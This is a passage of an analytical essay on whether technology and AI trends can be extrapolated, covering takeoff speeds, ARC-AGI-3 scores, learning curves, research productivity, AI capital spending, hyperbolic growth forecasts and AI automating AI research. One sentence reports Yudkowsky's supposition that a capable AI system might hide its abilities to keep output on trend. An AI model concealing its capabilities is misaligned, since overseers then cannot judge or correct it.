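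Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Christiano's main argument. Anyone who can build an impressive machine this year could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and if that one was valuable, someone will have built it. He expects smooth progress mainly on measures that people are trying hard to improve. On other measures, a neglected opportunity can produce a sudden gain when someone notices it.

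AI Impacts' results fit this fairly well. It separated measures of a single feature, such as a ship's size, from measures of overall performance, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. It found 73 jumps across the 16 feature measures and two, neither of them large, across the six performance measures. But six trends are too few to be conclusive, and jumps in features are easier to find because features are easier to measure.

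Yudkowsky replies that progress looks smooth in retrospect because by then people know which measure to plot. *Astral Codex Ten* illustrates this with an imaginary AI system whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. A chart drawn later will show the same steady growth in both years.

DeepMind's AlphaGo far surpassed earlier programs at the board game Go when it appeared. A participant in a discussion quoted by Astral Codex Ten accepts that progress would have looked continuous on a chart of Go ratings inside DeepMind's London office from 2014 to 2018. But nobody outside could see that chart, and it covered only four of the 54 years in the history of computer Go. The same participant says there will always be some measure, group or period for which "a straight line (more or less) fits".

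This objection is mathematically correct, because rescaling can turn any rising series into a straight line. For example, the jumps in the Royal Navy ship data disappeared once someone chose a hyperbola. But the choice of measure can also produce a jump, for instance if someone measures the speed of short messages instead of the capacity of the cable.

Each of them also has favourite examples that support his case only weakly. Christiano's side cites ships as a case of gradual improvement, although ships had some of the most frequent jumps in AI Impacts' data unless the trend was hyperbolic. Yudkowsky cites the Wright brothers, but airspeed records had no jump of more than ten years' progress until 1956. Christiano's best example, chess, and Yudkowsky's, nuclear weapons, both hold up. *Astral Codex Ten* calls this exchange of analogies "reference class tennis".

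Christiano avoided most of the problem by choosing his test in advance. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double. He still put the chance of a sudden takeoff at about one in three.

Growth could pass Christiano's test and still be fast. If world output grew hyperbolically, a doubling that took four years would finish two years before a doubling that took one year began, so Christiano would have been right. But the formula would reach infinity two years after the one-year doubling began.

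Yudkowsky doubts that economic output would show the change in time. Regulators could keep useful AI systems off the market for years, and a capable system might hide its abilities, so output could stay on trend until a sudden break. This is a reason to specify a second measure in advance, such as a test of the systems themselves, but it doesn't justify choosing the measure afterwards.

### Was ARC-AGI-3 a jump?

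Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of AI systems, seem to have jumped in 2026. The test consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported the following record scores, shown with the equivalent odds.

| Date | AI system | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
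| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.68 |

The July score can't count as a jump under AI Impacts' method, which compares a new point with the earlier rate of progress. There was only one earlier record, and one record isn't enough to calculate a rate.

The two scores before September, from March and July, were about 30 percentage points apart, a rise of 7.4 points a month. GPT-6 Astra's score in September, six weeks later, was another 32.5 points higher. That rise would have taken more than four months at the earlier rate, so GPT-6 Astra was about three months early. But when the scores are converted to odds, which have no ceiling at 100%, the September score was slightly behind the trend. The odds doubled 1.6 times a month from March to July and about 1.5 times a month after that.

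The ARC Prize Foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with software that uses OpenAI's own methods to manage the model's working memory, and the model scored 99.9%. Compared with the other scores, that would be a jump equal to about six months of progress measured in odds, or eight months measured in percentage points. But the earlier records used the foundation's standard software, so the gain is partly due to the change in software.

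Two points are not enough to establish a trend, so no departure from a line through them could be robust. New benchmarks often have this problem because their designers pick tasks that current systems fail.

AI Impacts had no history of the world's largest ships when it assessed the *Great Eastern*, so it used the Royal Navy's ships as a substitute. Testing older AI models on ARC-AGI-3 would be the most direct way to fill in its missing years, but most of them would probably score close to zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better substitute because it combines easy and difficult tests. Its record has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024.

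## What keeps an exponential trend going, and what ends it?

Even a nearly straight trend line, like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, does not show why the trend should continue. A forecaster who knows what drives a trend can at least ask whether the driver will last.

Steady percentage growth can arise in two main ways. A quantity can drive its own growth, as savings do when the interest stays in the account. In Kurzweil's derivation, for example, computers help people design better computers. Another quantity that is growing exponentially can also drive the trend. The best-documented technologies seem to rely heavily on this second mechanism. Factories make more units each year, firms pay for more research, or investors put in more money, and the trend slows when that input stops growing.

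### Sahal's result

Wright's law says nothing about dates. It links the unit cost, c, to cumulative production, Z, which is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

c = aZ^(−b)

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out what follows if Z grows exponentially at a rate r, so that Z = Z₀e^(rt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

c = aZ₀^(−b) × e^(−brt)

The first part, aZ₀^(−b), is the initial cost. Cost therefore falls exponentially at the rate br, as in the general form of Moore's law, although the decline is not caused by the passage of time itself.

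For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate b at 0.380 and r at 0.318. Multiplying the two gives 0.121, so prices fall by 11.4% a year. The next table repeats the calculation for four more of their products.

| Product | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Fall in cost per doubling of production | Yearly fall in cost, calculated | Yearly fall in cost, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
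| DRAM | 89% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Solar modules | 37% | 23% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Beer | 16% | 15% | 3.4% | 3.5% |

The last two columns agree partly because of how they were calculated. If cumulative production had grown by exactly the same percentage every year, the fitting method would have made them agree whatever had caused costs to fall. Cumulative production comes close to such steady growth because a running total smooths out good and bad years.

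Causation can also run the other way, since lower prices attract more buyers. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) describes a model by the economist William Nordhaus that includes both effects. Suppose demand would grow at a rate d if prices stayed the same, and each 1% cut in price adds ε% to sales. Production then grows at r = d + εbr, which rearranges to r = d/(1 − εb). With solar's value of b, d = 10% and ε = 1.5, production grows at 23% instead of 10%. But as long as εb is less than 1, r is zero when d is zero, so this feedback can speed up growth but can't sustain it alone.

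If production levels off, cumulative production rises linearly, and its growth rate falls from r to r/(1 + rt) after t years. The price of solar modules would then fall by 10% in the first year but by only 3% in the tenth. After ten years a module would cost 58% of its starting price, compared with 30% if production had kept growing at the old rate.

Production can't be the whole explanation. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee, who found large improvements in technologies that manufacturers had hardly begun to produce. Magee and colleagues also found costs falling exponentially in fields where patenting, their measure of experience, was not growing exponentially. Research is the obvious other explanation.

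### Eighteen times the research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide the growth of a technology into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The OECD explains that the second factor is spending on research and development divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so it includes money spent on equipment and materials and is not a headcount.

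Transistor counts doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a constant growth rate of 35% a year with continuous compounding. Over the same period the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18. Bloom and colleagues get a factor of 8 if they use patents to estimate how much of each firm's research was on semiconductors and count only that share. One of their broader counts gives 26. Intel's research alone gives 347, but that is weak evidence about the industry, because in 1971 Intel was three years old and did 0.4% of the industry's research.

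Other fields follow the same pattern. According to the magazine Asterisk, yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how growth would slow if research effort stopped growing. Bloom and colleagues suggest that each advance makes the next one harder. If research productivity falls as a power of the level already reached, and the effective number of researchers becomes constant, the growth rate after t years is g/(1 + nt), where g is the old growth rate and n is the rate at which research effort used to grow. For chips, n is 0.068, so the growth rate would halve in about 15 years, and a doubling would then take four years instead of two.

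This is the same formula as for solar, with research in place of production. Cumulative solar production had been growing at a rate of 0.318 a year, so its growth rate would halve in about three years if annual production levelled off. A trend that depends on a fast-growing input slows down soon after the input levels off.

### Do the measurements hold up?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object to Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea, which assumes that each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen more than 60,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. Transistor counts fit both assumptions equally well.

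The definition also varies across the case studies. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count years of life gained rather than percentage growth in life expectancy. A commentary on the Equitable Growth website adds that nobody should be surprised if it takes far more people to double a density that is already 32 million times the original.

These are good objections to the title. Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit, and that their claim is that sustaining exponential growth has taken ever more research. The objections don't refute this narrower claim, which is the one that matters for extrapolating a trend.

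The measure of effort is also open to dispute. Guzey and colleagues start from the factor of 8 and halve it because firms now use semiconductors for many things besides processors. They then divide by four, assuming that the best engineers have moved to software, and halve it again because old firms become slow. These adjustments would mean that research productivity had doubled, but all three are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues themselves think it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant.

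Their point about talent does expose a weakness in Bloom and colleagues' method, which relies on wages to adjust for ability. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, the engineer who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard, only 22% more than the average for men with a degree. If exceptional engineers earn so little extra, researchers can't tell from wages whether an industry has lost them.

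The blog Nintil tried to separate research on shrinking transistors from chip design. It counted only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips for other firms, and the industry's equipment suppliers. Their effective research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil treats this as a match for the lowest estimate of Bloom and colleagues, but that estimate covers 43 years rather than 20. Nintil's figure implies growth of about 10% a year, faster than in Bloom and colleagues' main estimate.

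Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticise comparing each year's growth with the same year's research, because research builds up a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth over many years. This could matter a great deal where research budgets have risen and fallen. It matters less for chips, because when research effort grows at a steady rate, effort ten years earlier grew at the same rate, and so did the stock of knowledge.

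Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measure ideas directly by matching patents to US firms from 1977 onwards. Patents per dollar of research rose, and so did "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its productivity stayed fairly steady. The growth that remained after accounting for patents declined, and Fort and colleagues point to factors common to all firms. The argument in Asterisk is that markets have become worse at turning inventions into productivity, as would happen if farmers didn't buy better seeds. Such problems could explain slow growth in the whole economy, but they are a poor explanation for chips, where progress is measured by the number of transistors on a product, not by how many customers want it.

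### Roadmaps and replacements

Firms probably treated the doubling of transistor counts every two years as a target and spent what it took to meet it. It would be a strange coincidence if research spending had risen just fast enough to sustain that pace without such a target. Bloom and colleagues note that many people in the industry saw the doubling as a target.

Moore's law may owe its steadiness as much to planning by the chip industry as to physics. From the 1990s until the mid-2010s, the industry published roadmaps that set out which features future chips should have and when. A new generation of chips needs machines, materials and design software from many companies at the same time. A machine that is ready two years early has no buyers, and one that is two years late delays everyone else. A shared schedule reduces both risks and gives each firm a reason to expect its competitors to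 keep to it.

A roadmap doesn't guarantee that the engineering will work, as the stall in clock speeds showed, or that there will be money for the factories. According to *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, a 1998 paper, the price of a chip factory seemed to double every three years. The capacity of a memory chip quadrupled over the same interval. A factory that sold as many chips as its predecessor could spread twice the cost over four times as many bits, which halved the factory cost per bit. If customers had wanted only twice as many bits, the factory cost per bit would not have fallen. The schedule therefore depended on the number of bits sold growing almost as fast as chip capacity.

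A trend can continue after one technology reaches its limits if another replaces it. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on computing research, says that the industry had kept growing exponentially for a century by inventing a way around each barrier. The pace still varied between technologies. Before transistors, from 1890 to 1960, computing performance for a given price doubled only every seven years.

Replacing old technologies with new ones produces exponential growth only under fairly strict conditions. Suppose each new technology can reach 100 times the performance of the last. If one arrives every 13 years, performance doubles about every two years on average. If the next takes 26 years, or improves on the last only tenfold, the average growth rate halves. If the number of technologies is fixed, growth slows to zero, as in the product of S-curves that Ge and colleagues proposed. People also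 have to think a successor is worth paying for, and after 1976 nobody thought that of a faster aircraft engine.

Bloom and colleagues considered whether new technologies might appear often enough to make up for the rising difficulty of progress within each one. For the US economy as a whole, they found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while total factor productivity grew no faster. Guzey and colleagues reply that total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, when the number of transistors on Intel's processors rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Because a measure that can fall during such progress is weak evidence about technology, the economy-wide figure leaves the question open and is a less firm result than the chip figures.

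### How fast are the inputs to AI growing?

AI progress depends on several inputs, and most of them have been growing very fast. Training compute has roughly quadrupled every year since 2010, mostly because budgets grew. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute for the largest language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020.

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet planned to spend $725 billion on artificial intelligence in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in Banker's Bulgarian report *Технологичните компании ще похарчат 725 млрд. долара за изкуствен интелект през 2026* (2026). Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that the total had risen to as much as $740 billion by the time the companies published their third-quarter results.

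These sums cover all capital spending, though most of it goes on chips and data centres. Their growth also overstates the growth in computing power when prices rise. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* attributes part of Meta's increase to more expensive components. If component prices rose by 20%, 77% more money would buy about 48% more hardware.

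Growth of 77% a year can't last long. The planned $725 billion is already more than 2% of US output, which is about $32 trillion a year. The table projects the same growth rate forward and compares the result with today's output.

| Year | Spending at 77% growth a year | Share of today's US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 22% |
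| 2032 | $22 trillion | 70% |
| 2033 | $39 trillion | 123% |

Spending would match today's output in a little over six and a half years. If output grew by 5% a year in money terms, spending would catch up in a little over seven years. These companies sell and build outside the United States too, but comparing their spending with world output would add only two or three years. The growth rate has to fall well before then, although the calculation doesn't show when.

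Training compute faces an earlier limit. If spending grows by 77% a year and performance per dollar by 32%, its past rate for graphics processors, the amount of computation that companies buy grows 2.3-fold a year. The computation used for training has been growing fourfold a year. At those rates, if a training run used 5% of one year's purchases, a run within six years would use a full year's purchases. Training compute could then grow only as fast as total purchases, even if spending had not slowed.

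Finance will probably become a constraint long before the size of the economy does. Finance.ua reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports that Moody's, a credit rating agency, warned that such spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at six companies.

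Even a high forecast implies slower growth in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the operators of the largest data centres could spend up to $1,163 billion. That would be 57% more than the $740 billion for four companies, but the growth would be lower if the bank counted more companies. Some of the growth may come from other companies, since SpaceX plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

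### Why slower spending need not mean equally slow progress

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. In a 2020 study for OpenAI, Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet at labelling photos had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

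These efficiency gains multiply with increases in spending and improvements in hardware. Someone who spends twice as much on chips that are twice as good, using methods twice as efficient, has eight times the "effective" computation. The table combines each efficiency estimate with hardware that improves by 32% a year.

| Computation needed halves every | Doublings of effective computation a year, spending up 77% | Doublings a year, spending flat | Slowdown |
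|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 | 2.8 | 23% |
| 8 months | 2.7 | 1.9 | 30% |
| 14 months | 2.1 | 1.3 | 40% |
| 16 months | 2.0 | 1.2 | 42% |

So if spending stopped growing, effective computation would still grow at 58% to 77% of its old rate, provided the other two inputs kept improving.

Chips also stay useful for several years, so a freeze in spending would slow growth in the supply of computation gradually. If spending had grown by 77% every year and then stayed at $725 billion, the companies' cumulative investment would still rise by 43% in the first year and 30% in the second, before allowing for equipment that wears out.

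### Ord's case for a slowdown

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027. He argues in a series of essays that developers have gained little from enormous increases in computation, and that the cheapest increases are nearly over.

Part of his argument comes from a scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. It says that a language model's prediction error is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so halving the error requires about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation. That would take ten years if computation grew fourfold a year, and more than sixteen if it grew only 2.3-fold, the rate at which companies' total purchases have been growing.

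Ord also thinks that reasoning models gave the field a boost that it can't repeat at the same price. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that work. At first this was a tiny part of the training budget, say 1 unit against 99 for everything else. Spending ten times as much on it raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase brings the total to about twice the original, and a third to about eleven times. Developers can instead let a model think for longer on each question, but then they pay for the extra computation every time someone uses it.

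His arithmetic is sound, but small reductions in prediction error have accompanied large gains in what models can do. The scaling law also applies to a fixed training method, whereas the efficiency estimates describe improvements in the method.

A modest slowdown in spending growth would also be hard to see. Suppose gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index are proportional to the doublings of effective computation, and the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months. If spending growth fell from 80% to the 57% that Bank of America's estimate implies, the index would gain about 13 points a year instead of 14. The appreciable slowdown that Ord expects would also require efficiency gains to weaken, or a unit of effective computation to yield less capability than before.

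### Could AI research make up the difference?

The main counterargument is that AI systems will do more and more of the research that makes AI efficient. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, observes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, more researchers can make up for falling research productivity, and AI could supply them. If Fort and colleagues are right, economic growth may depend more on other constraints, but AI could still speed up the technical work.

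A single boost to research effort would not be enough to sustain the trend. In the earlier calculation for chips, doubling research effort once and then holding it constant doubles the growth rate at first, but the rate returns to its old level after about seven years and keeps falling. AI would have to increase research effort every year, which is possible if each generation of systems does more of the work than the last.

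AI research also uses a lot of computation, because developers test new methods by training models with them. If those experiments are the bottleneck, extra AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips, and slower spending growth would reduce efficiency gains too. The last column of the table would then understate the slowdown. But if AI researchers could learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, efficiency might improve faster while spending growth fell.

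## Can a growth trend be extrapolated to a singularity?

An exponential trend never reaches infinity. A quantity that doubles every year is enormous after a century but still finite, so predicting a singularity from an exponential trend requires another premise. Kurzweil expects life to change completely once computing power reaches a certain level. Others argue that growth is faster than exponential and follows a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date.

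### Kurzweil's 2045

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil set the singularity for 2045. He estimated that a computer needs 10¹⁶ calculations a second to do what a human brain does, so ten billion brains come to 10²⁶. On his trend, $1,000 would buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent $1 trillion a year on computers, each year's new machines would perform 10³⁵ calculations a second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He expected machines to match humanity in the early 2030s, but he didn't think that change would be profound enough to count as the singularity.

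The date therefore depends on the level of computing power that Kurzweil chose. If computing power doubles every year and a million times the power of human brains is enough, the singularity arrives ten years sooner.

It depends even more on the growth rate. The $2,000 computer that Kurzweil described in his reply to Tuomi ran a billion instructions a second. Reaching 10²⁶ a second for $1,000 by 2045 takes about 57 doublings, or one every nine months. The performance per dollar of graphics processors doubled only every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, and at that rate 57 doublings take more than 140 years. His assumption about spending looks better, since four companies alone planned to invest $725 billion in 2026.

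Even if computers reach the predicted speed on schedule, the forecast still needs an argument that they will transform anything. Kurzweil expected the software to come from brain scans. Under the scaling law that Ord cites, a billion times as much computation would cut a language model's prediction error by about 64%, but even small cuts have accompanied large gains in ability. We therefore can't infer what a machine can do from its calculations per second, let alone how quickly laboratories, factories and governments would use it.

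### When a growth formula reaches infinity

Suppose that the growth rate of a quantity y depends on its size:

growth rate = s·y^B

The constant B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, the growth rate is always s and the trend is exponential. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as y does. The yearly gain is then s·y^(1+B), and integrating from a starting size y₀ gives

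y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − Bst

As y goes to infinity, the left side goes to zero. This happens when t equals y₀^(−B)/(Bs). Today's growth rate, g, is s·y₀^B, so the formula simplifies to

years until infinity = 1/(B·g)

The hyperbolic curve at the start of the report had B = 1 and g = 10%, so it reaches a singularity after ten years. The next table starts from growth of 3% a year, roughly the growth rate of the world economy.

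| B | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth rate once y is ten times as large | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3% | never |
| 0.1 | 93% | 3.8% | 333 |
| 0.25 | 84% | 5.3% | 133 |
| 0.55 | 68% | 10.6% | 61 |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 33 |

With B = 0.55, the first doubling takes 19 years, the next 13, and the one after that 9. Infinitely many doublings fit into 61 years.

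Any B above zero, however small, eventually produces a singularity, but small values are hard to detect. With B = 0.1, the growth rate rises from 3% to 3.8% over nearly seventy years, a change that a few recessions could hide.

Ed Felten says in his CITP essay on the singularity that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Christiano objected in a comment on the essay that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run. The population growth rate, for example, rose from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and finally 1%. The historical record supports Christiano, and the best-known forecast of this kind also came from population growth.

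### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in *Science*. Most animals compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population would develop better technology and grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

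population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

In the terms used above, B is about 1. The typical error was only 7%, and the equation predicted that population would become infinite in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. Von Foerster and his co-authors named Friday 13 November. TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen and was using the equation to get attention.

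Earlier data seemed to support the date. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Estimates made at different times should be stable in this way if growth is hyperbolic, but not if it is exponential.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions. HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*, a German news summary, gives the figure for 2024.

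| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The formula predicted world population well for three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographers' projections, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms finds population still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Actual and predicted population cross at about that time, so a small difference in the population estimates is enough to explain the disagreement.

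In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was ahead of the forecast, but only because in the 1960s it had grown faster than the formula predicted. By 1987 the formula required growth of 2.5% a year, while the actual rate was about 1.8% and falling, so the forecast had already failed. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who dates the peak in the population growth rate to the early 1960s. The growth rate is therefore a better test of a hyperbola than the level, which can stay on track for decades after the acceleration has stopped.

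UA.News also wrongly calls the model exponential. The error in the doomsday forecast came from assuming that the growth rate would keep rising, whereas exponential growth has a constant rate. The formula gave a population of 2.8 billion in 1960, growing at 1.5% a year. Exponential growth from that point gives 7.5 billion people in 2026, only about 10% too few. The closeness is partly luck, since actual growth was above 1.5% for about four decades and below it afterwards.

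The rate stopped rising because people began to have fewer children as they became richer. Von Foerster's feedback loop depends on a larger and more productive society turning its extra food into extra people, which stopped happening in the twentieth century. The birth rate is now a little under half what it was in 1960. HeadTopics cites a United Nations projection that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

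The trend would have ended anyway, because there is a biological limit to how fast a population can grow. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so even if all of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. From late 2022, the formula gives a growth rate higher than that.

The fit also did not establish the date as firmly as its error range suggested. The web article *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve, and finds that a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also looks like a reasonably good fit. That curve should predict no better, because it requires population to be growing by about 1.6% a year now, nearly twice the actual rate.

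### The dispute over long-run output

Economists have used the same reasoning for the world economy. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that each person has a small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the result, so technology improves faster when there are more people. If people also have more children whenever technology lets them feed more, the population growth rate is proportional to population, so B = 1. Kremer found roughly this relationship for most of human history.

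Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, proposed a different shape, in which the economy grew exponentially within successive periods of hunting, farming and industry. In his account, output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each completed period, and each period's growth was about a hundred times faster than the last. He tentatively suggested that a fourth period might begin within a century, with output doubling in days.

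David Roodman, a researcher who has modelled the same history, points out that Hanson's version also reaches infinity in a finite time if the pattern continues. If each period lasts for eight doublings and output now doubles every 25 years, the industrial period would last 200 years, the next two years and the one after that about a week. The infinite series of periods would end a little over two years after the industrial one. Hanson estimated the factor of a hundred between periods from only two transitions.

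Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) adds random shocks to the hyperbolic formula and fits it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He found B to be about 0.55 and the median date for infinite output to be 2047. Starting from today's 3% growth, the same B gives a date 40 years after 2047. For the formula to reach infinity in 2047, the economy would have to be growing by almost 9% a year now, about three times the actual rate.

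Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, disputes both the data and Kremer's regression. Most population figures for the distant past are guesses, and archaeological evidence suggests that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions rather than one smooth global rise. He also argues that the regression shows only that the growth rate has increased. If growth had been slow and constant for ten thousand years and then jumped once, in the Industrial Revolution, the regression would still show a positive relationship between population and growth, because the fast growth would have come when populations were large.

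Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against B = 1, but that any B above zero is enough for a singularity. He also defended Kremer for checking whether the errors around the fitted curve looked random, since every curve fits if the errors may take any form. Fitting a hyperbola to a single jump in growth would leave long runs of errors in the same direction, so this check can in principle distinguish the two.

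Roodman is right about the mathematics, but his own test gives Garfinkel's view some support. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was surprisingly high compared with the model's predictions (p of about 0.1), as one would expect if growth had come in episodes. He accepts that episodes may describe history better. The early data are probably too poor to settle the matter, even with careful statistics.

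Recent data are much better, and they count against a constant B of 0.55. World output has grown about eightfold since 1960, so with that B the growth rate should have roughly tripled, from around 5% a year in the 1960s to 16%. Instead it fell to about 3%. Kremer's mechanism implies such a slowdown once richer people stop having more children, because extra output no longer leads to extra inventors. A history of accelerating growth is therefore weak evidence for a singularity now, unless something else can replace the extra people.

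In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs that computers and other capital were beginning to replace workers. He reasoned that if they could do so without limit, capital's share of income should rise, capital should grow faster than output and productivity growth should increase before growth took off. Most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share had been rising, but so slowly that the economy would need about another century to reach the point at which growth could take off.

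These tests are better than fitting another curve because they measure the proposed cause and can fail long before the predicted date. The productivity test still fails, because American total factor productivity grew more slowly from 2019 to 2025 than from 2000 to 2007. But Nordhaus's data end before AI agents came into wide use, so the other measures need updating.

### A hyperbola fitted to AI

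Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, tried the direct approach with AI. The post is partly a joke, with a countdown to the millisecond, but the method is explicit. Pedersen took five series and fitted a hyperbola to each:

x = k/(T − t) + c

T is the date of the singularity. The series were scores on MMLU (a general knowledge test), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code written by the coding assistant Copilot, and the number of AI preprints about "emergent" behaviour.

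Fitting a hyperbola to all five series together did not produce a date for the singularity. The fit kept improving as the date moved later, because a hyperbola with a distant singularity is almost a straight line, so the best fit was always the latest date Pedersen allowed in the search. He then looked for individual series that fitted best at a particular date. Only the count of preprints did, with a singularity in 2034. He concluded that human excitement about AI was growing hyperbolically, while the machines were improving steadily.

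Neither half of that conclusion follows. Test scores can't go to infinity, because they stop at 100%. Pedersen plotted the logarithm of the amount of text a dollar buys, so the straight line he found is exponential growth. Copilot's share of code had only two data points, and a hyperbola of this kind can always be made to fit them perfectly.

A subtler problem with the preprint result is that Pedersen never tried fitting an exponential. The slope of an exponential with growth rate r also grows at rate r, while the slope of the hyperbola grows at rate 2/(T − t). The two curves match closely around the middle of the data if T is 2/r years after that midpoint. A count that grows by 20% a year will therefore seem to have a singularity about ten years after the midpoint, and repeating the fit five years later with equally recent data will move the date by five years. This is Kelly's phantom singularity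 again, although here the fitted curve does have a finite date. To find a real singularity, the analyst has to show that the percentage growth rate is rising.

Epoch compared eight curves, including both, but several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so those data do not establish a finite date for a singularity either.

### AI that improves AI

AI could replace population growth as the way technological progress produces more researchers. A richer society no longer has more children, but an AI company with better software can run more artificial researchers on the same chips. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Whether it follows depends on how quickly research gets harder.

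Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes that AI has taken over all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. In a simplified example, one artificial researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes 2 papers and 2 months. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 1.5 and just over 1.1 months, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 8 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether each doubling needs more or less than twice as much work as the last.

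Forethought expresses this through the returns to research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Call it ρ. If S is the level of software and Q is cumulative research, then S = Q^ρ. With research proportional to S, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − 1/ρ). This is the formula for a singularity, with

B = 1 − 1/ρ

So B is above zero whenever ρ is above 1. Forethought reports estimates of ρ, most of them from Epoch, for several kinds of software. The last column of the table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

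| Field | ρ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until infinity |
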